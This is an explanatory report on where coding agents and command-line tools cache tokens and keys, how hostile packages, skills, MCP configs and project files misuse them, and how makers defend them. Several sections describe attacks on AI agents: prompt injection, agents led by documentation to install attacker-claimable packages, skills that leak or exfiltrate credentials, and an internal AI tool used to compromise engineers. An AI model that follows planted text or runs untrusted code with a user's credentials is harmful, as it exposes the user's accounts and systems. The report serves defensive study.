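# Cached credentials in coding agents and command-line tools: how they are misused and how they are protected

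## What is a cached credential, and why does it matter who runs the code?

A cached credential is a token, key or session secret that a tool keeps on the machine so the user does not have to sign in again. Developers collect many of them. Git, the program most developers use to track changes to code, can keep one for the site that hosts the code. A cloud provider's command-line client keeps one for the provider's servers. A coding agent, a program in which a language model reads files, runs commands and calls services to do software work, keeps one for the company that runs the model and often several more.

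The same machine also runs a lot of code that the developer did not write and has never read, such as packages, editor extensions and build scripts. Nearly all of it runs under the developer's operating-system account. A program running this way, called a same-user process, has the developer's file permissions. It may be able to read a cached credential and send it elsewhere, or it may start the signed-in tool and have that tool use the credential.

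### One sign-in, from the browser to the saved tokens

Many of these tools sign in through OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to an account without giving it the password. Denniss and Bradley (2017), in *OAuth 2.0 for Native Apps*, set out how this should go for software installed on the user's own device:

1. The tool opens the user's ordinary browser at the service's login page.
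2. The user signs in there, with a second factor if the service demands one, and approves the request.
3. The service sends the browser to an address that leads back to the tool, with a short-lived authorization code attached. On a desktop this is often a temporary port on the machine itself.
4. The tool receives the code and presents it to the service.
5. The service returns an access token and, usually, a refresh token.

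The tool then saves both tokens. Because the user logs in through the browser, the tool never handles the password, only the tokens. Tools used to show the login page in their own window, where they could copy the user's password and cookies. Denniss and Bradley rule out that design.

*OAuth 2.0* (Hardt, 2012) defines an access token as a string that represents an authorization with a particular scope (the set of actions and resources it permits) and duration. The tool attaches the token to every request and renews it, without the user seeing either step. Access tokens are short-lived, and the one in the sample response in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) expires after 3,600 seconds. When the access token expires, the tool sends the refresh token, a longer-lived secret, to the server that issued it and gets back a new access token, sometimes with a new refresh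 token. The tool sends the refresh token only to that server, never to the services where the work takes place.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, follows the pattern closely. According to OpenAI's *Authentication* documentation page as of June 2026, users log in through a browser, and Codex then caches the login details in a plaintext file or in the operating system's credential store. Codex renews the tokens before they expire, so regular users seldom have to log in again. Its command-line program and editor extension share one cached login.

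### Why a service accepts a token from anyone

Most access tokens are bearer tokens. Jones and Hardt define these as tokens that any party in possession can use in the same ways as any other holder, without having to prove that it holds a cryptographic key. A service that receives one checks whether the token is genuine, is current and permits the request, but not who sent it.

Multi-factor authentication does not change this, because it happens in the browser at step 2, before the token exists. The token records that the user passed. Microsoft's *Token theft playbook*, a guide for incident responders, explains that a thief who replays a stolen token in Microsoft's sign-in system gets in because the authentication requirements already count as met. But some services bind tokens to one device or one copy of a program, and a thief cannot use a bound token without the matching key.

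A login that isn't bound to one machine can be copied to another. For machines without a browser, one of OpenAI's fallback methods is to sign in on another computer and copy the cached file across. A thief could use a copy of the file just as easily, which is why OpenAI tells users to treat it like a password.

The refresh token is more useful to a thief than the access token, which may stop working within an hour. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security*, published in 2025 by the IETF, which maintains the standard, calls refresh tokens "an attractive target" because each one represents the full access that the user granted to the tool, and anyone who replays it can obtain new access tokens.

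### API keys, environment variables and credential stores

An API key is a simpler credential, a static secret that identifies an account to a service until someone revokes it. It needs no browser step or renewal, which makes it convenient for scheduled jobs but also means that a copied key may still work months later. In the November 2026 documentation of its coding agent Claude Code, Anthropic contrasts the two kinds and calls the API key a "static credential". From version 2.1.242, developers who pay through Anthropic's Console, the site for metered use, can sign in without creating a key. Anthropic labels that route "recommended" and the key "legacy".

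Developers often give keys to programs through environment variables, which are named values that a process holds in memory and passes on to the programs it starts. This inheritance makes them useful, but it also exposes a key set in the shell for one tool to every other program launched from that shell, including a test script or a package's installer.

The same practice is common among MCP servers, which give an agent access to outside services through the Model Context Protocol. In *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025), Trail of Bits found that the official servers for Google Maps, Postgres and GitLab took their credentials from environment variables or command-line arguments, which the host application often filled in from a configuration file. In April 2025, one such file on macOS had permissions that let every user of the machine read it.

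Operating systems offer better storage for credentials than a plain file. macOS has the Keychain, Windows has the Data Protection API, and Linux desktops have wallets such as kwallet. All of them encrypt secrets, which protects them from other users and from anyone who steals the disk. Whether they also protect secrets from the owner's own programs is a separate question.

### Two programs, one user

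Desktop operating systems mostly separate users from each other. If two developers share a Linux server, neither can read the other's private files. But if one developer runs two programs, both run as that developer, and each can usually open whatever the other has saved. Unlike phones, desktops generally don't isolate apps from each other by default. In 2012, Hardt wrote only that an installed program's tokens might be safe from other applications on the same device "on some platforms".

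Claude Code on Linux, for instance, saves its login in a file that only the owner's account can read or write. This prevents a colleague with another account on the machine from reading it. An install script, which a package manager runs automatically while installing a package, can still read the file because it runs under the owner's account.

Encryption alone gives little protection here, because the system decrypts credentials for a hostile program running as the user just as it would for the user's own programs. Google (2024) acknowledged that on Windows, the Data Protection API guards Chrome's cookies and passwords against other users of the machine but not against malicious programs that run as the logged-in user, a gap that password-stealing malware exploits. Chrome 127 therefore began to tie the encryption to the identity of the application. The macOS Keychain can do something similar,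 because each item has a list of the programs that may read it without prompting the user.

### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

Ambient authority is access that a program has because of where it runs, without anyone granting it for the task. An install script needs to unpack some files, but it also gets access to the developer's SSH keys, cloud logins and network connection because it runs in the developer's account.

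Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), the classic account of how a program's permissions can be misused, describes an incident some eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there wrote usage statistics to a file in its own system directory, so the operators gave it permission to write anywhere in that directory. The compiler also let users name a file to receive debugging output. The company's billing records were in the same directory, and one user, who had learned the name of the billing file, gave it as the file for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, even though the user did not, and the billing records were lost.

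Hardy considers several obvious fixes and rejects each one. The compiler could refuse names in other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse names in the system directory, but some people had legitimate access to that directory, and its name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code. It could refuse the billing file by name, but there were other sensitive files, and there would be more. The problem, Hardy concludes, was that the compiler "runs with authority stemming from two sources", the user who started it and the operators who installed it, and could not specify which authority it was using for a given write. Hardy proposes using capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and authorize the holder to use it. Users would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and they could not give it a capability they did not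 have.

A modern build tool can have the same problem. Suppose the tool holds a token for publishing packages under a company's name, and it reads what to publish and where from a project file. A contributor who can edit this file but isn't allowed to publish packages changes it. The next time a developer runs the tool, it publishes what the contributor specified, using the company's token. The tool has no bug in the usual sense, and the contributor never sees the token.

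### Credential theft and use in place

Attackers can therefore exploit a cached credential in two ways. In credential theft, they copy the credential to use it elsewhere. With use in place, they make a signed-in tool on the victim's machine act for them, without copying its credential. Malware in packages of the build system Nx used the second method in August 2025, when it ran AI command-line tools already on developers' machines.

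Stealing a credential and using it in place can cause the same immediate harm, such as a deleted repository. A thief has to read the secret and get it off the machine, but can then use it long after the victim has cleaned the laptop. The thief's requests come from an unfamiliar computer, which defenders can look for. An attacker who uses the tool in place only has to start a program on the victim's machine or influence one that is already running. That access lasts only as long as the foothold does, but the requests come from the victim's own computer and usual address.

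Several common defences work on one side only:

| Defence | Attacker copies the credential | Attacker uses the signed-in tool |
|---|---|---|
| Credential store that releases the secret only to its tool | Blocks a silent copy | No effect; the tool reads its own secret as usual |
| Token bound to one device | The copy fails elsewhere | No effect; requests come from the right device |
| New refresh token at every renewal | Exposes the copy once thief and owner have both tried to renew | No effect; there is only one holder |
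| Narrower scope | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |
| Revocation | Ends the access | Ends it until the user signs in again, if the hostile code is still there |

A dispute in the summer of 2026 was about this difference. *Skipping the lock*, by the research team at the security company Silverfort, showed that Claude Code 2.1.185 on macOS stored its login in the Keychain in a way that let any process running as the same user read it, including the refresh token, without a prompt. On the same system, Anthropic's desktop app protected its secrets with a password prompt that appeared when another program tried to read them. Anthropic closed the report 19 minutes after it arrived, saying that it already treats same-user processes as fully trusted. According to Expert Insights' news report *Disputed Research Suggests Claude Code CLI Leaks Credentials On macOS* (2026), Anthropic reasoned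 that hostile code in the account could wait for the tool to use the token, or capture the password when the user typed it.

That reasoning is sound against a patient attacker, and no lock on the stored item would prevent use in place. But much malware doesn't wait. A password prompt would stop an install script that runs once, takes what it can read and exits, or at least draw attention to it. Anthropic seems to have partly agreed. It kept its classification but told Silverfort that it was tracking a tighter access rule for the item as a change "worth making".

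### What coding agents add to older tools

For years, Git and cloud clients have cached credentials and malware has tried to steal them. Such a client does what its command line tells it to, so an attacker who wants to misuse it must first get code running on the machine or tamper with something the client reads as configuration. A coding agent chooses its own commands, partly based on text that strangers wrote, such as source files, bug reports, web pages, and replies from other services. Prompt injection is text of this kind that a model follows as if its user had written it. It may let an attacker who has no code on the machine get the agent to run some.

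*From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) applies Hardy's analysis to agents. An agent's two masters are the person who installed it and whoever wrote the document or tool description it last retrieved. The agent's position is in one respect worse than the compiler's, because the compiler received the file name in a separate field, whereas an agent receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's text as one stream of language. Most agents show an approval prompt before they run a command or edit a file, but users can usually switch it off.

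Ordinary software flaws add to the risk. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) reports that when a developer cloned and opened a malicious repository, it could run commands through Claude Code's project settings and steal the developer's Anthropic API key.

A coding agent may also store credentials for several services in one place. SecretSpec's *Claude Code Stores OAuth Tokens in Plaintext* reports that, after the developer signed in to several remote MCP servers, the credentials file of Claude Code 2.1.257 on Linux contained the access tokens for those servers. Silverfort found that the macOS Keychain item also held such tokens, and noted that these connections might give access to both a company's code and its internal documents. A thief who once had to find the git and cloud client credentials separately may find the equivalent of both together.

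Agents also handle program output differently. When an ordinary script prints a token by mistake, the token appears in a terminal window or a log. An agent captures the output and feeds it to the model, so the token becomes part of the text the model works from, and someone who can question the agent may be able to extract it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, examined 17,022 skills, which are downloadable bundles of instructions and scripts that extend an agent, and found credential leaks in 520. Of the 1,371 issues they attributed to carelessness rather than malice, 1,007 came from printing or logging a secret. Many agents run skills directly on the user's machine, where the skills inherit the environment variables and credential files of the program that started them.

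An agent or AI tool inside a company may have access to more systems than any one employee's laptop. Hegelich and colleagues quote a description of a tool with that much access as "a remote-administration system with a chat window". They recount how, in the October 2026 theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, the attackers planted a tampered program on one developer's machine, used an internal AI tool to compromise two more engineers, and obtained a token for deploying software.

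## Where do coding agents and command-line tools keep their credentials?

A signed-in tool usually keeps its credential in a file in the user's home directory or in the operating system's credential store. Which one it uses depends on the tool, the operating system, and sometimes on whether the store was working at login. The table below gives the defaults for seven tools.

The rows for Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and GitHub's two tools come from their makers' documentation. The row for Amazon's cloud client comes from *Your AI coding assistant is leaking secrets* (2026), a survey of 14 AI tools by the security company Netwrix. Antigravity CLI is Google's replacement for its earlier coding agent, Gemini CLI. According to the independent reference site Agentpedia, Google ended Gemini CLI for individual accounts on 18 June 2026 but still offers it to some business customers. Agentpedia and the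 tutorial site Real Python report that Antigravity CLI uses the operating system's credential store.

| Tool and date of information | macOS | Linux | Windows | If there is no working store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Nov. 2026 | Keychain | `~/.claude/.credentials.json`, mode 0600 | Same file in the user's profile folder, with that folder's access rules | On macOS, writes the file that it uses on Linux, mode 0600 |
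| Codex, Sept. 2026 | `~/.codex/auth.json`, plaintext | Same | Same | Makes no difference; the file is the default |
| Copilot CLI, July 2026 | Keychain | GNOME Keyring or KWallet | Credential Manager | Asks the user, then writes `~/.copilot/config.json` in plaintext |
| GitHub CLI, July 2026 | System credential store | Same | Same | Writes a plaintext file |
| Antigravity CLI, 2026 | Keychain | Secret Service keyring | Credential Manager | An early version asked for a new login at every start |
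| Cursor CLI, Aug. 2026 | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented |
| AWS client, May 2026 | Plaintext files in `~/.aws` | Same | Same | Makes no difference; the files are the default |

On Linux and macOS, the last three digits of a file's mode set the permissions for its owner, its group and everyone else. Mode 0600 lets the owner read and write the file and gives other accounts no access. With 0644, every account on the machine can read it, and with 0777, every account can also change it. OpenAI's guide to using a Codex login on build servers, *Maintain Codex account auth in CI/CD (advanced)*, sets the credential file to 0600 and its folder to 0700.

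Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL), which runs Linux programs on a Windows machine, complicates these permissions. Netwrix reports that Windows files appear there with mode 0777 by default, so a credential file that other Windows accounts can't read is open to every account on the Linux side. This matters if several people, or a compromised container, share the Linux side, but it changes little on a single-user laptop, where the user's programs could read the file anyway.

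Cursor states only that its command-line program keeps credentials "securely stored locally". Netwrix lists Cursor's folders but doesn't identify the file that holds the login. It found that every account on the machine can read Cursor's conversation logs, which include any token a user pasted into the chat. Netwrix also looked at open-source tools that use plaintext by default. Continue, a coding assistant, writes the user's API keys into its configuration file unless the user substitutes environment variables. OpenClaw, an agent that works through messaging services such as WhatsApp and Slack, keeps its model credentials and WhatsApp session in plaintext files.

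### When the credential store is missing

Developers often sign in on machines where no credential store is available. A server without a desktop may have no keyring, and the Keychain may be locked when someone connects to a Mac remotely.

Claude Code on macOS normally writes its login to the Keychain. If that write fails, for example because the Keychain is locked in an SSH session, it saves the login in plaintext to the file it would use on Linux, with mode 0600. An audit that checks only the Keychain could therefore miss a login that a developer created over SSH. Anthropic documents how to move the login back to the Keychain. A Console login that creates an API key instead fails until the Keychain is writable.

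The newer Console sign-in creates no API key. It saves its login as a "profile" in an Anthropic folder separate from Claude Code's own, by default `~/.config/anthropic` on macOS and Linux.

GitHub's two command-line tools behave differently when they have no credential store. Copilot CLI, GitHub's coding agent for the terminal, asks the user before saving a token in plaintext, according to GitHub. The GitHub CLI, an older program for working with repositories and issues, writes the token to a plain text file if it finds no credential store or has trouble using one, according to GitHub's *gh auth login*, which doesn't mention asking the user first. ManKier's *gh-auth-login*, a July 2026 copy of the manual, has the same wording.

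Antigravity CLI at first had no working fallback for some users without a keyring. In *Antigravity CLI (agy) fails to persist authentication state in WSL 2 environment*, a thread on Google's developer forum, they reported having to sign in every time they started the program. Some installed a keyring with a blank password, which ended the repeated logins. But anyone who copies such a keyring can open it, so it protects the token little better than a plain file. Users later reported that version 1.0.1 fixed the login problem.

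A tool can also avoid storing credentials in plaintext unless the user chooses it. gcx, the command-line client for the monitoring service Grafana Cloud, writes a plaintext credential only if the user has turned off keychain storage. Otherwise, Grafana Labs' *Keychain credential storage* explains, the configuration file contains only a reference to the credential, tied to that file's path, the credential's owner and the server it is for. The reference does not work from a copy of the file, so a user who copies the file has to log in again. A thief who takes the file gets no usable credential, but a hostile program on the developer's machine could still run gcx commands.

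### Codex's three settings

Codex lets the user choose where it keeps its login. The setting has three values:

- `file` writes the login to `auth.json` in Codex's own folder.
- `keyring` uses the operating system's credential store and fails if there isn't one.
- `auto` uses the store if it is available and otherwise writes the file.

OpenAI's *Sample Configuration* for Codex listed `file` as the default credential store in May 2026, and the Chinese edition still did in September. A Codex user who has not changed this setting therefore has a plaintext login file, even on a Mac with a working Keychain.

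Codex has a separate setting for the tokens it receives when the user signs in to MCP servers, and its default is `auto`. On a Mac, the MCP tokens therefore go into the Keychain while the Codex login stays in a file. SecretSpec, which makes software for managing secrets, points out that Claude Code on Linux offers no such choice and keeps both in one credentials file.

A file is easier to move than an item in a credential store. Codex's `auth.json` file holds an access token, a refresh token and an ID token, which identifies the user. OpenAI tells companies that want to copy a Codex login to a build server to switch to file storage first. It recommends API keys for most automation and offers copying a login only for trusted private machines.

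### What a credential store stops

A credential store's encryption protects credentials if someone steals the disk or obtains an old backup, but a plaintext file offers no such protection unless the whole disk or backup is encrypted. On a running machine, a plaintext file with mode 0600 protects credentials from other accounts just as well as a credential store does.

The operating system's credential store also prevents some accidental leaks. A developer can commit a credential file to a repository, paste it into a support ticket, or copy it into a container image with the rest of a folder. OpenAI warns Codex users about the first two. An item in the Keychain is much harder to leak in these ways.

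How well a credential store protects an item from other programs run by the same user depends on the operating system and on how the tool saved the item. According to a source-code comment in *Add the ability to explicitly specify a credentials store*, an October 2025 change to Codex, only Codex can read its credentials in the keyring unless the user grants access to another program, while other applications running as the same user can read the credentials file. The claim about the keyring is roughly true of the macOS Keychain when a tool stores its own item and the item's access list names only that tool. It is too strong for Windows, which decrypts stored credentials for any program running as the logged-in user. Google added its own protection to Chrome for this reason.

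Even on macOS, the way a tool stores a credential can undo the Keychain's protection. The GitHub CLI used to keep its token in a plaintext file, `hosts.yml`, which Netwrix still lists as the storage location. GitHub later moved the token to the system store, and Oliveira and Fiser of the security company Trend Micro praise the tool for this. But on macOS the GitHub CLI reads and writes the token through Apple's command-line utility for the Keychain. Developers use the utility so that the Keychain sees the same program even after they rebuild their own. A developer's comment linked from GitHub's discussion points out that anyone who can run the utility can read the password. Any process running as the same user can run it. Silverfort found the same practical result in Claude Code 2.1.185.

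The GitHub CLI also has a documented command that prints its token, listed in Arch Linux's *GH-AUTH(1)* (2024). Copilot CLI uses this command to get the GitHub CLI's token when it finds no credential of its own. A hostile install script could do the same, so storing the token securely may only change how a process running as the same user copies it, not prevent the copying.

### Editor extensions that share one store

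Visual Studio Code (VS Code), a code editor, gives its extensions an interface called SecretStorage for saving credentials. GitHub Copilot's extension and Cline, a coding agent that runs inside the editor, both use it. VS Code encrypts all extensions' secrets, stores them in a single database, and keeps the encryption key in the operating system's credential store.

VS Code's secret storage interface gives each extension its own secrets, but extensions run without a sandbox and with the same permissions. According to Netwrix, a malicious extension can open the database, fetch the key and decrypt what other extensions saved. It may also be able to impersonate another extension, because VS Code identifies extensions by a publisher and name that their authors write into a file. An attacker can therefore get every extension's secrets if the developer installs one malicious extension or if the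 attacker tampers with one already installed.

### MCP configuration files

Many MCP servers authenticate with an API key from the agent's configuration file rather than through a browser sign-in. A Mac user may therefore have a Claude Code login in the Keychain and a company's database password in a plaintext file that Claude Code reads.

These files collect credentials that used to be in separate places. Netwrix gives the example of a file with a GitHub token, an Azure token, a Slack token and a database password. Anyone who can read that file gets access to the code, the internal messages and the data. Trail of Bits found long-term keys stored in plaintext for both official servers, such as GitLab's, and third-party tools, such as a connector for the design program Figma.

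Some MCP configuration files are also meant to be shared. Claude Code reads `.mcp.json` at the top of a repository, and teams commit it so that everyone gets the same servers. If a developer commits a token in that file, everyone who can read the repository can read the token, and the token stays in Git's history after someone deletes the line.

Oliveira and Fiser collected the source code of 19,402 MCP servers and found that 9,294 of them (48%) recommend storing credentials in a `.env` file, a plaintext list of environment variables that a program loads when it starts (*Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials*, August 2025). They describe the alternative as writing the credential into a JSON configuration file, which is also plaintext. Netwrix reports the 48% as the share of servers that recommend plaintext storage, but the figure covers only those that recommend a `.env` file.

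The 48% covers only one of two plaintext methods, so the full share could be higher. Oliveira and Fiser do not give a figure for the second method or say how many of the servers need a credential. They also counted what the servers' code and instructions recommend, which may differ from what users do. Netwrix uses the figure to conclude that nearly half of all MCP setups pass credentials to the server process at launch, which goes further than this evidence.

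In Codex, a user can write a token directly into the settings for an MCP server or, to keep the secret out of the file, give the name of an environment variable that contains it, as OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* shows. Using a variable makes the file safe to share, but a developer who sets that variable in a shell startup file is still storing the token in plaintext.

Oliveira and Fiser built a better workaround for a server that connects to Jira, a work-tracking system. They put the key in the operating system's credential store, and a small script fetches it when the server starts. They wrote the script because they found no way to refer to a stored secret in Claude's desktop app. The server still receives the key as an environment variable, and another program running as the same user could run the same script.

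### Which credential is in use

A machine may hold several credentials for one tool, and the tool may not use the one from the latest login. Claude Code chooses credentials in a fixed order, starting with a cloud provider's credentials if the user has selected a provider, then two environment variables, then a script that fetches a key, and only later a subscription login. In an interactive session, it asks the user once before using an API key from the environment, but in scripts it uses the key without asking.

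Copilot CLI also checks environment variables first, including two that other GitHub tools read. GitHub warns that such a variable "silently overrides" the stored login, so a developer who once set a powerful token for a release script may be running Copilot with it. After an incident, someone who revokes the stored login but forgets the variable leaves a working credential in place.

Environment variables can also reach the commands that an agent runs. Codex can remove variables with KEY, SECRET or TOKEN in their names before it starts a command, but OpenAI listed this filter as off by default in September 2026.

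### What each credential can do

The same agent may accept credentials with very different powers. The makers document the following differences.

| Credential | How long it lasts | What its holder can do |
|---|---|---|
| Claude subscription login | Claude Code renews it until the login expires | Make model requests, use the account's connections to outside services, schedule tasks, and use Remote Control |
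| Claude Code token from `setup-token` | One year | Make model requests |
| Anthropic Console API key | Until someone revokes it | Make requests that Anthropic bills to the organization |
| ChatGPT login in Codex | Codex renews it after about eight days | Use Codex on the machine and in OpenAI's cloud, within the permissions of the user's workspace |
| OpenAI API key | Until someone revokes it | Use Codex on the machine and OpenAI's API, with little or no access to cloud features |
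| Fine-grained GitHub token for Copilot CLI | Depends on how the user created it | Use Copilot, plus any repository access that the user added |
| Classic GitHub token for the GitHub CLI | Depends on how the user created it | At minimum, read and write the user's repositories, read organization membership, and manage gists (shared snippets) |

Reusing another tool's token is convenient, but it can give a coding agent more access than it needs. Copilot CLI needs only the Copilot Requests permission, and a user can create a token with little else. But if the user has signed in to the GitHub CLI and not to Copilot CLI, Copilot uses the GitHub CLI's token, which allows changes to the user's code.

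OpenAI also offers ChatGPT Enterprise customers access tokens for scripts. These tokens work without a browser and, unlike API keys, carry the user's workspace access. Anthropic supports workload identity federation, in which a job proves its identity and receives a short-lived credential instead of using a stored secret.

Developers use Claude Code's `setup-token` command to create a one-year token for build servers and scripts that can't open a browser. Claude Code prints the token once without saving it, and the developer puts it in an environment variable. Netwrix warns that if a build pipeline runs Claude Code with approval prompts turned off, a stolen token gives "unrestricted shell execution on any machine where the token is used". Anthropic, however, states that the token can only make model requests.

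Anthropic correctly describes Claude Code as running shell commands on the machine where it is installed, with that machine's permissions. A thief who uses the stolen token on their own computer can have Claude Code run commands there, which they could already do without it. The token does not let them back into the build server. They can still use the victim's subscription for up to a year, which is a good reason to keep the token out of build logs.

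An attacker may still find another way to run commands on the build server, such as compromising it or planting instructions in a file that the agent reads. Turning off approval prompts makes planted instructions much more dangerous, whichever credential the pipeline uses.

A stolen subscription login is more serious because it can give access to Remote Control, which lets users direct a Claude Code session on their own computer from a phone or browser. Netwrix describes an attack in which a thief with the login joins a session that the victim has left open. If the victim has turned off approval prompts, the thief can run commands on the victim's computer. The attack needs an open session, which the `setup-token` credential can't establish.

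Anthropic's documentation describes a subscription login that expires, with a warning three days before, after which the user has to sign in again. This contradicts Netwrix's claim that the refresh token can produce new access tokens "indefinitely" until someone revokes it. A thief with the login can use the services connected to the victim's Claude account, but not servers the victim set up on the laptop with keys in local files. Netwrix is therefore also wrong that the login lets a thief use any MCP server the victim has configured. On Linux, though, a thief who copies the whole credentials file also gets the remote MCP servers' tokens and can use them without Claude.

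## How does hostile code come to run with the developer's access?

A child process, which is a program started by another program, runs under the same user account and inherits its parent's environment variables unless the parent withholds them. An install script that a coding agent starts through a package manager therefore has the same access as one the developer runs by hand.

Wiz's *MCP Auto-Execution* lists what cloud developers typically pass down to child processes in this way, including keys for Amazon's cloud, API keys, and the connection to an SSH agent. An SSH agent is a program that holds unlocked SSH keys and signs with them on request. A child process normally can't copy a key out of the SSH agent, but it can use the signatures to log in to the developer's servers.

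Hostile code therefore gets much the same access however it arrives. The routes differ in what starts the code and what the user must agree to first.

### Packages that an agent installs, builds or tests

The TrapDoor campaign of May 2026 spread through the public package registries for JavaScript (npm), Python (PyPI) and Rust (Crates.io). The Hacker News (2026), citing the security company Socket, reported more than 34 malicious packages in over 384 versions, the first on 22 May. Phoenix Security's *TrapDoor Supply Chain Campaign* dates the start to 19 May. The packages were disguised as utilities for cryptocurrency and AI developers and collected SSH keys, cloud credentials, browser data, wallets and environment variables.

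The TrapDoor packages ran their code at a different point in each registry, according to Notebookcheck. The npm packages used an install script. The Python packages ran their code when another program imported them, and fetched the main payload from a web page that the attackers could update. The Rust packages used a build script, which runs when a developer compiles the project. Blocking install scripts, as some companies do, would therefore have stopped only the npm packages. A developer or agent who installed one of the Python packages safely would still have run its code when a test suite imported it.

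Socket detected the malicious packages in a median of under five and a half minutes. Anyone who installed one before it was detected had already run its code, and the npm version of the malware left copies of itself in scheduled tasks and Git hooks.

When an agent installs a package, the user only approves a prompt with the package's name in it, or decides nothing if they have switched prompts off. Agents also pick packages from text that nobody has checked. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* reports that the security company Pandex examined 8,565 `llms.txt` files, which software makers publish to guide AI agents through their documentation. Pandex found 237 references to packages or web domains that were missing, mistyped or out of date, many of which anyone could claim.

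Pandex published its own harmless packages under such names, and an agent ran one within four minutes. In its tests, a user asked an agent to build a project from the vendor's documentation. GPT-5 Luna and Sol ran the planted package at least 90% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 at medium effort ran it 30% of the time. There was no hidden instruction to detect. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) quotes the researchers on one such case, in which the install command was in the vendor's own file and only the package was missing from the registry. A user who compared the approval prompt with the official instructions would have found that they matched.

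### Project files that run when a folder is opened

A repository can contain settings for the tools developers use on it, and some of those settings are commands. If a tool runs them as soon as it starts, the developer runs a stranger's code just by opening a folder. To prevent this, toolmakers add a trust prompt, which asks whether the user trusts the folder before the tool acts on its contents.

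Anthropic had to repair this prompt in Claude Code three times in the autumn of 2025:

- In September, it reworded the prompt. According to the advisory in GitLab's *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* (2025), the old text asked whether the user trusted the files but did not explain that accepting let Claude Code execute them without asking again.
- In October, it disclosed CVE-2025-59536, a bug that could let a project's code run before the user had accepted the prompt. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) notes that the victim had to start Claude Code in an untrusted folder. OpenCVE's *Claude Code's startup trust dialog could lead to Command Execution attack* (2025) lists version 1.0.111 as the fix and rates the severity 8.7 out of 10.
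- In November, it disclosed a similar flaw involving the package manager Yarn. Merely asking Yarn for its version number made it load plugins named in the project's configuration, as GitLab's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025) explains, and this could happen before the user answered the prompt.

Codex had a related flaw, CVE-2025-61260. Techzine's *OpenAI Codex CLI contained dangerous MCP security gap* reports that a file in a repository could point Codex to a settings folder in that repository. Codex then started the MCP servers listed there without asking the user. It also didn't check whether a server's entry had changed, so an attacker could get a harmless version accepted into a project and replace its command later. OpenAI fixed the flaw in version 0.23.0, thirteen days after the security company Check Point reported it in August 2025.

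Wiz found a flaw (CVE-2026-12957) in the VS Code extension for Amazon Q Developer, Amazon's coding assistant. The extension read a list of MCP servers from the project and started them once the developer activated Amazon Q. Each server inherited the developer's full environment. In Wiz's demonstration, the project file used the developer's Amazon session to look up which account it belonged to and sent the result to a server, without needing to read a key. Wiz reported the flaw on 20 April 2026, and Amazon deployed a fix on 12 May.

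AWS and Wiz disagree about whether the victim had to trust the workspace. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026), Amazon's bulletin of 23 June, states that the flaw "requires the user to trust the workspace when prompted". Wiz wrote that there was no prompt and no check of whether the user trusted the folder. According to The Hacker News (2026), the missing step was consent for the MCP servers themselves. Both accounts would then be partly right, since the editor has its own general trust prompt. This doesn't explain what happened if a user declined that prompt. Amazon Q now shows the command and lets the user reject it. Version 1.65.0 of the underlying language server fixes this flaw, but Amazon recommends 1.69.0, which also fixes a second flaw that let a project's links lead outside the trusted folder.

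In October 2026, a security company and two vendors disagreed over how much the trust prompt protects users. Forever Security had found that a web page stored in a project could read other files on the disk, including SSH keys, if the developer opened it in the browser built into Codex, VS Code or Claude Desktop. According to Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026), Anthropic and Microsoft declined the company's reports because the user would already have trusted the project, although Anthropic accepted another company's report filed a day later. Forever's Gal Weizman replied that everyone clicks "Trust", since the agent is unusable otherwise, and that the prompt "provides zero protection to the user".

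Declining the trust prompt does protect a developer, which is why it mattered that Claude Code could run code before the developer answered. But Weizman has a point about the prompt. Developers have to answer it before looking at the project, and a single yes lets the agent read the files, follow their instructions and run their commands.

### MCP servers, skills and editor extensions

Some add-ons run because the user chose to install them. An agent starts a local MCP server as a child process and starts it again in later sessions. An editor starts its extensions similarly. With a skill, the model reads the instructions, decides whether they suit the task, and runs the accompanying scripts. In each case the user decides once, at installation, but the code may change afterwards. Google Cloud warns of compromised extensions, poisoned updates and hijacked publisher accounts, all of which bring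 in new code without a new decision by the user. An MCP entry that fetches the latest version of a package has the same weakness.

Skills are the best measured of the three. Chen and colleagues found credential leaks in 520 of 17,022 skills, a random tenth of the 170,226 in a 12 February 2026 snapshot of SkillsMP, a large skill marketplace. They used keyword searches and code analysis to pick out 3,156 skills that handled credentials suspiciously. They ran each of these with Claude Code in a container stocked with fake credentials, with markers for tracing any leak. Each skill ran three times on an ordinary task and three times with hostile text in the material it processed. Three reviewers then examined the 1,427 skills that had shown warning signs and judged 907 harmless, 437 careless and 83 malicious.

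The 520 skills had 1,708 separate issues:

| Type of issue | Skills | Issues |
|---|---|---|
| Secret printed or logged | Careless | 1,007 |
| Secret written into the skill's code or documentation | Careless | 249 |
| Secret passed in an exposed place, such as a command line | Careless | 110 |
| Secret left in temporary files or command history | Careless | 5 |
| Remote control of the machine | Malicious | 176 |
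| Disguised code | Malicious | 116 |
| Theft of keys or variables, or tricking the user | Malicious | 28 |
| Sending data out, for example by recording keystrokes | Malicious | 12 |
| Use of the machine to mine cryptocurrency | Malicious | 4 |
| Lasting access to the machine | Malicious | 1 |

These are different risks for the person who installs the skill. A secret written into the code is usually the author's own, so the author is exposed. A printed secret is often the user's, but it goes to the model rather than directly to a thief. Of the careless skills, 237 behaved normally on ordinary tasks and leaked only when the researchers added hostile text.

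Chen and colleagues call 89.6% of the affected skills exploitable because 466 of them leaked a credential while running, most of them through printed output. Only 68 skills, about one in 250 of the whole sample, sent credentials to an attacker's server. One of them advertised weather forecasts, but its script read the user's credential file and sent it to the attacker. The true share may be higher, because the code analysis tracked secrets only within single functions in Python and JavaScript.

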